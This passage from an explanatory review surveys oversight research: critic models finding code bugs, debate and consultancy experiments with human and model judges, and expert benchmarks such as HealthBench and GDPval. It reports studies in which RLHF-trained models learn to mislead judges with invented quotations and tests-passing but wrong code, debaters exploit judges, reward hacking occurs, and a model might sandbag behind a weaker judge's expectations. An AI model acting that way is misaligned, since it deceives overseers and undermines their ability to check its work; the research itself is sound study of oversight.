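Contractors from the same pool then reviewed the programs without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline a task. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than these contractors did. Other contractors, who didn't know who or what had written each review, preferred the models' reviews to the human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, and preferred CriticGPT's 63% of the time on natural ones.

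The team's choice of bugs probably made the models' lead look smaller than it was. The contractors had tried to pick inserted bugs that a critic model sometimes missed, and the natural bugs were all ones that a person had found. QuALITY's hard questions had the opposite bias, because Pang and colleagues kept those that hurried people had failed. However, CriticGPT had trained mostly on similar inserted bugs. ChatGPT beat the contractors without such training.

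It is unclear how much of this result reflects a capability gap, although these reviewers had the same code as the model and no short time limit. McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for the contractors' poor showing, in order of importance: the contractors made fewer comments, they sometimes didn't know the software library, and some of the bugs were very hard. Writing fewer comments may reflect effort more than ability, since a reviewer who has found one serious problem may feel the job is done, whereas a model can easily go on listing problems. The researchers also thought it was surely possible to find people who would beat the models. The study therefore puts the date when models outperformed experienced contractors at finding bugs in short programs at mid-2024, but it doesn't give a date for the best reviewers.

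The models listed more problems, but they also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT, but McAleese and colleagues still called the rate quite high. In one of their examples, a function was supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir, and ChatGPT's code checked whether the path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly objected that a folder with a similar name, such as /safedir2, would get through, but it overstated the severity of other issues in the same function.

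The researchers then gave some contractors a critique from CriticGPT to edit. Raters preferred the edited critiques to an unaided contractor's review 60% of the time. Contractors working this way caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. They mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and seldom added their own. In Bowman's trial, people with a model scored about 10 points above the model alone, so they contributed something it lacked. Here the contractors helped by removing false alarms. They might have found more bugs if they had read the code before seeing the model's list, but the researchers did not test this.

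CriticGPT's comments did not significantly help contractors judge solutions to hard contest problems. The researchers showed the contractors pairs of solutions, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and gave them 20 minutes to pick the right one without running the code. The contractors' accuracy fell steeply as the problems got harder. The researchers suspected that the comments didn't help because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a passing solution but had sampled only one critique. So by 2024 a model given enough attempts could write contest programs that experienced contractors struggled to judge, at least without running them.

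McAleese and colleagues concluded that language models had become too good for ordinary people to evaluate reliably on their own, a standard that Cotra said no published work had met in 2021. They cited models' scores on GPQA, which measure how well models answer questions, not how well people judge the answers. Their own results support the conclusion better. In one check, they ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT raised a problem, contractors who read the critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. When a second contractor rated flawless answers without a critique, the rating was substantially lower only 6% of the time. Part of this gap is due to selection, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised.

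*Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), OpenAI's summary of the study for general readers, acknowledges that contractors sometimes made mistakes after reading about a bug the model had invented. It also warns that even an expert with a model's help may be unable to evaluate an extremely complex answer.

### Wrong answers that people approve

Developers commonly train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a separate "reward model" learns to predict their ratings, and developers train the language model to score well on those predictions. If raters miss certain mistakes, the training may reward answers that contain them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens when nobody intends it.

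"Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" used QuALITY, cut down to two options per question, and APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. For QuALITY, 35 hired judges, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the text and the model's argument for its choice. For APPS, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own inputs. Each group judged the answers a model gave to 250 questions before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which.

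Wen and colleagues trained the QuALITY model with a reward model based either on people's judgments of similar arguments or on the general preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programs. In a pilot, the students had checked each program with only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This reward agreed with the students' verdicts nearly as well as the students agreed with one another.

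| Task | Time limit | Wrong answers approved, before training | After training | All judgments that were mistaken, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, reward from judgments of arguments | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| QuALITY, reward from Chatbot Arena | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| APPS programs | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were barely more likely to be correct. When the reward was based on judgments of arguments, people were wrong 58.5% of the time on a two-option question, which is worse than random guessing. As a control, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for correct answers. Those models improved at the task and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong.

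Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, while wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first one. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer separate functions, so students relied on testing. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests and the original model's passed 58.3%, but only the trained model's program passed all of the student's own tests.

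Time limits were again part of the gap. At an ordinary reading speed, a person can read about 750 words of a QuALITY text in three minutes, and people used the full three minutes. The students spent an average of 558 of their 600 seconds on the trained model's programs. With more time, a reader would have caught many of the invented quotations, and a student with an hour might have written a test that the program failed. The time limits were the same before and after training, so they can't explain the increase in wrong approvals. But they probably gave the models more human mistakes to exploit, and nobody ran the same experiment without them. Wen and colleagues also didn't test more or less skilled judges, which they listed as a limitation.

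Their models had only 7 billion parameters, which is small even for 2024. The researchers didn't ask the students to solve the problems themselves, so the experiment doesn't establish whether the students or the models were better at the task. A programming student could quite possibly have outperformed a model this small and still have approved nearly half of its wrong programs. So judges can start to fail before a model outperforms them, if training pushes it towards whatever they tend to approve.

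### Patches that maintainers turned down

Wen's students judged unfamiliar programs in a hurry. The maintainers of an open-source project, who decide which changes go into its code, know that code far better. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has twice compared expert reviews with automated tests.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large projects. The projects' developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task. The model's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. METR's staff reviewed one attempt at each of 15 tasks and judged that none was fit to merge into the project without further work. Four of the 15 had passed the tests, but one of these still had a fault in its main function, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own. The reviewers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes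 to fix each of the four, about a third of the time the original work took. They did not maintain the projects and described their estimates as very rough.

In a larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three well-known Python projects reviewed 296 patches, or proposed changes, by five models. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that marks a patch as correct if it passes the project's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them.

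METR used that 68% as the standard for the models. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get a score of 50%. Even on this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were about 24 points lower than the automated ones, and METR estimated that they would turn down roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The standard itself is uncertain, because 68% of 47 patches has a standard error of about 7 points:

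√(0.68 × 0.32 / 47) ≈ 0.068

The true rate could plausibly lie between 55% and 81%, so the model that scored 50% might have a true score anywhere from about 42% to 62%. METR's intervals don't include this uncertainty. But the full 24 points would disappear only if the maintainers were much stricter with human patches than they seem to be.

The maintainers rejected patches that didn't solve the problem, broke other code, or were badly written by the project's standards. Only the first two are mistakes in the ordinary sense. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the overall pass rate hardly rose, but many patches that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, improved mainly on quality. METR suspected that better prompting would fix many of these faults and did not claim that the models were incapable of passing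 review. The models had a single attempt, while a human developer usually revises a patch after the maintainers' comments.

Passing the tests is therefore a weaker standard than satisfying the project's maintainers, though OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that tests taken from real patches can also be too strict. Expert reviewers in 2025 and 2026 were still finding faults that an automated check had missed. METR's results don't show how many faults the experts missed, because METR counted a patch as good whenever the maintainer accepted it. If a maintainer approved a patch with a hidden bug, as Wen's students often did, it would count as a success for the model. To measure how often maintainers miss bugs, someone would have to give them patches with known bugs, as McAleese and colleagues did with contractors.

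### Model reviewers at work in 2026

OpenAI built a much stronger reviewer after CriticGPT. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a model that can search a whole project and run its code, where CriticGPT saw only a short program. They deliberately let it miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a reviewer that wastes their time. The value of showing a comment is

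P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a missed bug wastes an hour of a programmer's time, a comment takes five minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another ten. A comment with a 50% chance of being right saves an average of 30 − 5 − 5 = 20 minutes. At 15%, the average is 9 − 5 − 8.5 = −4.5 minutes, so the programmer would be better off without the comment. The reviewer that finds the most bugs therefore isn't necessarily the best one, and CriticGPT's lead over the contractors in 2024 overstates its usefulness.

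By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 outside code changes a day. Programmers changed their code in response to 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, and Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks. So far they have found the reviewer about equally effective on human and Codex code, but when they cut its computing budget, its detection of known bugs fell faster in Codex's code.

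None of this compares the model with a professional reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) comes closer. It tested models as reviewers on 1,800 code changes that had introduced real bugs, taken from 98 open-source repositories and two large industry ones. The best reviewer used Claude Opus 5. Its top five comments caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging the change and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards. The researchers concluded that people still need to take part, since models miss at least a fifth of what people find.

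But people had missed every bug in the 64.2% group at the time of merging. Let H be the share of all the known bugs that people catch before merging. The model would then catch

0.796H + 0.642 × (1 − H)

of them, which is more than H whenever H is below about 0.76. So unless people catch more than three-quarters of these bugs before merging, the model finds more of them. The two percentages can't settle who is ahead without a good estimate of H. The calculation also ignores false alarms and any bugs that nobody has found yet, and a model may have seen some of the later fixes in its training data.

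False alarms may now be a larger problem for models than missed bugs. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) tested 12 model reviewers on matched pairs of correct and faulty chip-design code. The models rejected correct code more often than they missed bugs. On the hardest pairs, the best reviewer judged both versions correctly 77% of the time. The paper also found that tests with artificial bugs understate how often models miss real ones, which is a reason for caution about the CriticGPT study's results on inserted bugs.

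*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that programmers adopted 16.6% of the changes that AI reviewers suggested, a significantly lower rate than for human suggestions. The adopted AI suggestions also made the code longer and more complicated than the human ones did. Adoption depends on trust and convenience as well as accuracy, so a low rate doesn't prove that the models were wrong. In *ProjDevBench* (2026), a model's verdicts on whether programs broke the stated rules matched a majority vote of human annotators 85% of the time. The researchers treated the human vote as correct, so the model could at best have tied with the annotators.

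Professional reviewers may also be looking at less of the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 changes that AI agents had submitted to popular open-source projects. Of these, 84% had either no recorded review or only reviews by other agents, though some maintainers may have read the code without commenting. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study in which the people who did take part often directed the agent instead of checking its code independently.

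## Experiments in which the judge saw everything but was less able

A code reviewer normally sees the same program as the model that wrote it, but judges in early debate experiments rarely had the same information as the debaters. In July 2024, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, which included tasks with an article hidden from the judge and tasks with nothing hidden. They thought that the gap between judge and model should ideally come from differences in several abilities, not just from what each had read.

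### The same debates with and without a hidden article

Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and cut every question to two answer options, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. In three of the tasks, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. These were QuALITY, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles) and a version of GPQA in which the debaters received an expert's explanation of the right answer.

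In the other six tasks, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Five used only text: MMLU, GPQA without the explanations, school mathematics problems, artificial logic puzzles, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The sixth used college-level questions about images.

Gemini 1.5 Pro did all the arguing in the main experiment. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. In separate runs, each judge answered alone, after questioning a consultant, or after a three-round debate. The table compares debate with the judge answering alone.

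| Judge | Article hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden (text tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | debate no better | debate worse |
| GPT-3.5 | debate better | debate better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | debate better | no reliable difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | debate better | debate worse |

When the judges couldn't see the article, debate helped all of them except the weakest. But all four, including Gemma 7B, did best when they received the article and answered the question themselves.

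With nothing hidden, debate still beat consultancy on the text tasks, but most of its advantage over the unaided judge disappeared. GPT-3.5 was the only judge it reliably helped, and even this result is weak. Four judges took the same test, and if debate made no difference to any of them, at least one would reach p = 0.037 by luck about 14% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.037)⁴ ≈ 0.14

We can learn little about oversight from two of the judges. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so there was no gap in ability, and Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. They considered GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro the best stand-ins for a real overseer, and concluded that debate helped these two judges slightly or not at all. On the image questions, judges' accuracy with debate did not differ reliably from their accuracy unaided.

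The researchers read 24 debates in which the strongest judge had chosen wrongly. Twelve were about logic puzzles, where the judge had all the information, and in 11 of these the judge made a reasoning mistake of its own. The losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge did not use this correction.

Kenton and colleagues also suspected that their judges were unused to judging. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, and few models will have seen many debates. When the researchers asked judges to write out their reasoning before deciding, accuracy stayed the same or fell, perhaps because weaker judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning.

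In a second version of the experiment, the arguing model defended the answer it chose itself. On the text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the right answer 84% of the time. A judge that heard only this model was about as likely to be convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. When another copy of the model argued the other side, judges were much better at noticing a wrong choice, but they also rejected more of the right ones.

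The 84% also shows how able the debater was at the task, and the judges answered the same questions without help, so the researchers measured the gap in ability directly, with both sides seeing the same material. Khan and colleagues had tried a few debates without a hidden text earlier in 2024, but they used the same model as judge and debater, so there was no gap.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

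Kenton and colleagues listed the lack of human judges as a limitation. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used human judges with strong opinions about COVID-19. The researchers surveyed 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. The participants judged 121 claims, such as that cloth masks block viral particles less well than surgical ones. The claims and the answer key came from a dataset that experts had checked against scientific articles.

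Participants judged whether a claim was true, then judged it again after three rounds of either a debate, in which two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides, or a consultancy, in which one copy argued for an assigned answer. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

The difference came mainly from participants with mainstream views. Their accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate but fell from 63.4% to about 56% with consultancy. The sceptics' accuracy rose with both, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. Consultancy lowered accuracy most when a participant started with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. In the 140 sessions where this happened, only 49.3% of final judgments were right.

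However, the researchers gave the debaters and consultants a collection of web pages, some reliable and some misleading, and the judges saw only what GPT-4o chose to cite from it. So this experiment also had an information gap, although a less severe one than in the QuALITY experiments, since people already knew something about COVID-19.

Debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy may also be partly due to the order of the experiment. All 68 participants did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They didn't know much more, since before hearing any arguments they were right only 1.8 points more often than the consultancy judges. But careful people may gain more from hearing arguments.

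It is also unclear whether GPT-4o was more able than these participants. The main reason to think it was is that Rahman and colleagues chose claims they expected to be hard for non-experts. When GPT-4o judged debates without further instructions, it was right 69.8% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the participants and 70.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. GPT-4o scored up to 78.5% when the researchers told it to answer as a person with a participant's background and beliefs.

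### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Model judges in Kenton's experiment gained little from debate when nothing was hidden from them, but how much they gained varied, and the researchers could not say exactly when debate would help. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for a condition that predicts when it does. In their version of debate, one model proposes an answer and another copy of it, the critic, says whether it agrees, so neither has to defend an answer it judges to be wrong. A weaker model then sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is right.

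The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. Answers to both can be checked automatically. The baseline was a consultancy in which the model argued for its own answer without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges with a score called macro-F1, because accuracy can reward a judge who always gives the same verdict. Suppose 70 out of 100 proposed answers are right and the judge accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 70%, although it hasn't caught a single mistake. F1 is calculated separately for right and wrong answers. For the right answers it is

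2 × accepted right answers / (2 × accepted right answers + accepted wrong answers + rejected right answers)

which gives 140 / 170 ≈ 0.82. For the wrong answers it is zero, because the judge rejected none of them. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.41.

They tried five pairs of models. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone, and how many points higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy.

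| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model alone | Judge alone | Gap | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 8.5 | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 8.7 | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 13.2 | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 31.7 | +15.7 |
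| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 50.0 | +14.0 |

The stronger model solved more problems than the judge in every pair, but this did not predict whether debate would help. Among the programming pairs, the one with the widest gap gained nothing, while a pair with a gap of 8.5 points gained 14. (The gain for that pair was 7.3 points with a simpler prompt.)

A better predictor was whether the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones more accurately than the judge could from the problem and answer alone. In the three pairs where debate helped, the critic was clearly better at this. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, so the critic had nothing useful to add.

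The judge also has to test the critic's objection instead of just reporting it. For instance, if the critic gives an input that makes a program fail, the judge needs to work out what the program does with that input. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the judges checked the answer much less often once a critic joined. But neither condition was met in those pairs, so we can't tell from this experiment which one matters more.

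Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. The puzzles were much harder than the programming problems, and debate helped the most capable pairs, so some broader difference in ability might explain the results. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judges did just as well. One independent critique gave nearly all of the benefit at a lower cost.

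They were interested in debate as a source of reward for training stronger models. Developers already use AI models in place of human raters. Accepting a wrong answer rewards flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the three pairs that benefited, debate reduced how often judges accepted wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points and changed how often they rejected right ones only a little.

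The researchers did not train any models on these verdicts. According to Carro and colleagues, two other groups did so in 2026. One found that debate training reduced reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. The other raised accuracy on mathematics problems, but its debaters also learned to exploit the judge.

### Experts who settle the disagreement themselves

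A weak judge may do better if it has less to decide. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two strong models answer expert-level questions, including GPQA's, and kept the questions on which the models disagreed. In a debate, each model had to defend its original answer. In the other method, the models looked for the specific point on which they disagreed, and either could switch to the other's answer. A weaker model then gave the verdict.

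Judges were right 49.2% of the time after debates and 62.1% after the collaborative version. The score for debate is about what they would get by tossing a coin to choose between the two answers. For a weak judge, this fits the researchers' own model of the problem, in which accuracy after the discussion is approximately

P(both settle on the right answer) + P(they still disagree) × P(the judge picks correctly)

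In a debate, neither side can give way, so the first term is zero and accuracy depends entirely on the judge. A judge with no ability is right half the time. Suppose instead that the models settle on the right answer 40% of the time, settle on a wrong one 25% of the time, and still disagree the remaining 35%. The same judge, with no more ability, is then right about 40 + 35/2 = 57.5% of the time.

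Most of the improvement therefore comes from the stronger models correcting each other, and the judge largely accepts what they agree on. This is useful if the models are trying to be accurate. Jiang and colleagues assume that they generally are, but acknowledge that a fundamentally dishonest model could defeat both methods. A judge who relies on the models' agreement would have no protection if both were dishonest.

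### People judging Claude Opus 4.5

All of these judges except Rahman's participants were models. In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published results from 507 people who judged arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, which had no hidden text or special sources.

The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments that they expected most people to know little about, such as 3D-printed organs and exascale computing. Participants had to choose the true statement in each pair. In one pair, the true statement was that a supercomputer called Frontier became the world's first public exascale computer in 2022. The false one was that it became the first public petascale computer, a type that is a thousand times slower.

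Each false statement fitted a broader mistaken belief, in this case that nobody had yet built an exascale computer. Before seeing the pair, participants said whether they held the true or the false belief, and the researchers kept the two groups roughly equal in size. This made the questions harder for people than random trivia, because about half the participants started with a belief that pointed to the wrong answer.

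Most participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each arguing for one statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for an assigned statement, a format called consultancy. Participants could not use the web or other sources, and each judged only one debate or consultancy.

| What participants did | People | Right beforehand | Right afterwards |
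|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one consultant | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Read a debate, before discussing it with two models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% |

The gain from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran (p = 0.028). In that group, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 did the reverse. In the consultancy group, 16 switched to the right answer and 18 to the wrong one.

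The debate group also happened to start 10 points behind the consultancy group. A group that starts low partly by bad luck will tend to improve whatever it reads. Of the 92 people, 54 began with the wrong answer and 38 with the right one, and 23 changed their minds. If they had changed at random, the expected numbers would be

wrong to right: 23 × 54 / 92 = 13.5

right to wrong: 23 × 38 / 92 = 9.5

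This is a net gain of 4 people, compared with the actual gain of 15. So the low start probably accounts for about a quarter of the improvement, and the arguments for most of the rest.

The people who later discussed the debate had first judged it alone, just as the 92 had, so they can be added to the sample. Of the 324 people in the three groups, 157 (48.5%) were right before the debate and 190 (58.6%) afterwards. The gain of about 10 points is smaller than the headline figure but comes from more than three times as many people. The final score is also clearly above 50%, with a standard error of about 2.7 points, whereas the 57.6% from the 92 people alone is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%.

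Discussion did little to improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% after people talked to one another and from 54.3% to 57.1% after they talked to two models. Combining separate answers worked better. When the researchers took a majority vote of the judgments of three people who had read the same debate, it was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

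In a combined sample of people who judged debates, 61.3% were right overall, but those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74.0% of the time. Consultancy, in which people hear only one side, raised average confidence by 16 points without making them more accurate, so an overseer who relies on it may feel better informed without being so.

### Model judges that already knew the answer

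Carro and colleagues also gave the statements and debates to weaker models. Five of these were commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Before reading any arguments, all five were right far more often than the human participants.

| Judge | Alone | After a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
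| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only GPT-5.2's improvement was statistically significant, and Gemma 3, the small open model in the last row, ended up slightly worse than guessing. The facts behind the true statements were probably in these models' training data, so the commercial models had little to learn from debate. The researchers also concede that the gap between the commercial models and the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, was narrow. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about overseeing a much more capable model. The small models were further behind the debater but may have been too weak to evaluate the arguments, as Kenton's team thought Gemma 7B was.

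To give the judges more room to change their minds, the researchers instructed them to hold either the true or the false broad belief about each subject. Accuracy before the debate then fell to between 50% and 54%. Debate raised accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 53.8% to 60.9% for GPT-4o, but made no significant difference for the other three commercial models.

This is another artificial disadvantage, since the model still has the knowledge and is following an instruction to believe otherwise. The instructions also told the judges to revise their beliefs if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept the wrong answer might have been unconvinced or might have given more weight to the first half of the instructions, and the experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

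These model scores help to estimate how far Claude Opus 4.5 was ahead of its human judges. Carro and colleagues didn't report how often it would have chosen the true statement, because a debater must also be able to argue persuasively for a statement it knows to be false. But every commercial model they ranked below Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks was right at least 84.9% of the time, while people were right about half the time. Unless Opus 4.5 was unusually bad at these questions, it was more than 30 percentage points ahead of its judges. Even a three-person vote after a debate was right only 65.3% of the time, well below the score of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, working alone.

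The gap was largely in knowledge, though. A web search would show in a minute or two whether Frontier is an exascale computer, so a rule against looking things up probably accounts for much of the difference. On GPQA, by contrast, non-experts scored only 34% even with web access.

Carro's study also had no expert group. The researchers wrote the statements from reliable sources, and no specialists in the ten subjects checked them. The study therefore shows only that people did worse than models when scored against one answer key.

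### How each study established the gap

Researchers have measured the gap between judge and debaters on the task, inferred it from general benchmarks, or taken it for granted.

| Study | Judges | Material hidden from the judge | Evidence for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | weaker models | none on six of nine tasks | judge and debater answered the same questions alone |
| Rahman and colleagues | 68 people, and models | the debaters' web sources | assumed, mainly from the difficulty of the claims |
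| Elasky and colleagues | weaker models | none | both models solved the problems alone, and both checked answers |
| Jiang and colleagues | weaker models | none | defined as a difference in unaided accuracy |
| Carro and colleagues | 507 people, and models | none | judges measured on the task, debater inferred from benchmarks |

Jiang and colleagues give the most formal definition. They assign each model a capability, written κ, and assume that accuracy without help rises with it. A capability gap exists if the judge's κ is lower than that of the better of the two experts:

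κ(judge) < max(κ(expert 1), κ(expert 2))

In the stronger version, the judge alone would score lower than either expert alone. If the experts would score 60% and 45% and the judge 50%, there is a gap only in the weaker sense. They also prove that, under their assumptions, no method of consulting the experts can be guaranteed to help the judge unless such a gap exists.

The definition is useful because anyone can test it by giving everybody the same questions. But it treats ability as a single number, which the results of Elasky and colleagues suggest is too simple. The judge was worse than the critic at solving problems in all five pairs, but worse at checking answers in only three. A researcher who measured only solving would have expected debate to help all five. Oversight experiments would therefore do better to measure how well the judge and critic each tell right answers from wrong ones,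 since that is the judge's job.

General benchmarks are an even weaker guide, because they don't measure how far a model is ahead of a particular group of people on the experiment's questions. The weakest approach is to assume a gap because the questions look hard, since they may be hard for the model too.

Kenton's July 2024 experiment appears to be the first in which a weaker model judged debates with nothing hidden from it and the gap in ability was measured, though an earlier one may exist.

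Which experiment with human judges came first depends on whether debate is required. The 2022 MMLU participants also saw everything the model saw, but they worked with a single assistant, and its lead over them depended on which people the researchers counted. If debate is required, Carro's October 2026 experiment is the strongest candidate for the first, because Rahman's judges could not see the debaters' sources.

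## Expert judges after models matched their scores

Carro and colleagues had no specialists check their answer key, and the 2022 trial used a key instead of live experts. In both cases, the researchers could have hired specialists to do this work. Specialists can no longer do it once a model outperforms them, because judging whether the non-experts succeeded requires knowing more than the model.

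In Cotra's medical example, doctors compare the non-clinicians' model with one they have supervised themselves. If the model knows more medicine than the doctors, a difference between the two models could mean either that the non-clinicians missed a mistake or that they drew out something true that the doctors didn't know, and the doctors can't tell which.

An answer key has the same weakness, because people wrote it. Suppose a key is right on 92% of questions, a model is right on 98%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Among the questions where only one of them is right, the model is the one that is right

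(0.98 × 0.08) / (0.98 × 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02) ≈ 81%

of the time. Most of the model's apparent mistakes are then mistakes in the key. A weak judge can also underestimate a model. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, argues that tests of behaviour can establish only a minimum for the ability of a model that is at least as discerning as its judge, since such a model could answer just as the judge expects a weaker one to.

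### Physicians editing model answers

OpenAI's HealthBench, published in May 2025, includes a direct test of whether experts can still improve a model's work. It consists of 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own criteria for a good reply. A group of 262 physicians wrote the criteria and gave each one positive or negative points. A language model marks replies against them.

OpenAI also asked physicians to write the best replies they could. Some worked without AI, and others started from replies by OpenAI's September 2024 or April 2025 models. Physicians improved on the 2024 replies but, on average, not on the April 2025 ones. Physicians working without AI scored lower than the models.

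The strongest model of April 2025, o3, earned only about 60% of the available points on the whole test. The physicians therefore had room to improve its replies, but they either didn't notice what was missing or didn't think it worth adding. Doctors don't normally write long replies to strangers in a chat window, and the scoring rewards replies that cover many points, so the result is weak evidence that o3 was a better doctor than the physicians.

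Whether experts' corrections help matters more for sandwiching, because if they don't, a model that experts have supervised sets no higher standard for the non-experts than the model alone. The physicians still set the standard in another way, because they had written the criteria. A doctor with time to think about what a reply should contain may list points they would leave out when writing one. But a reply gets no credit for a correct point that no physician thought of.

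### Professionals comparing models with their peers

Experts can also choose between two finished pieces of work, which is easier than improving one. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations for OpenAI's *GDPval*. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based each task on real work and supplied the finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or legal document.

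For 220 of these tasks, other professionals from the same occupation read the request and its files, then ranked unlabelled versions of the work by a person and by models. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Every model attempted each task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model.

The best model in 2025 came close to the professionals. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports much higher scores for models from the following spring.

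| Reported | Model | Graders rated it as good as the professional's work or better |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 47.6% |
| April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 83.0% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 84.9% |

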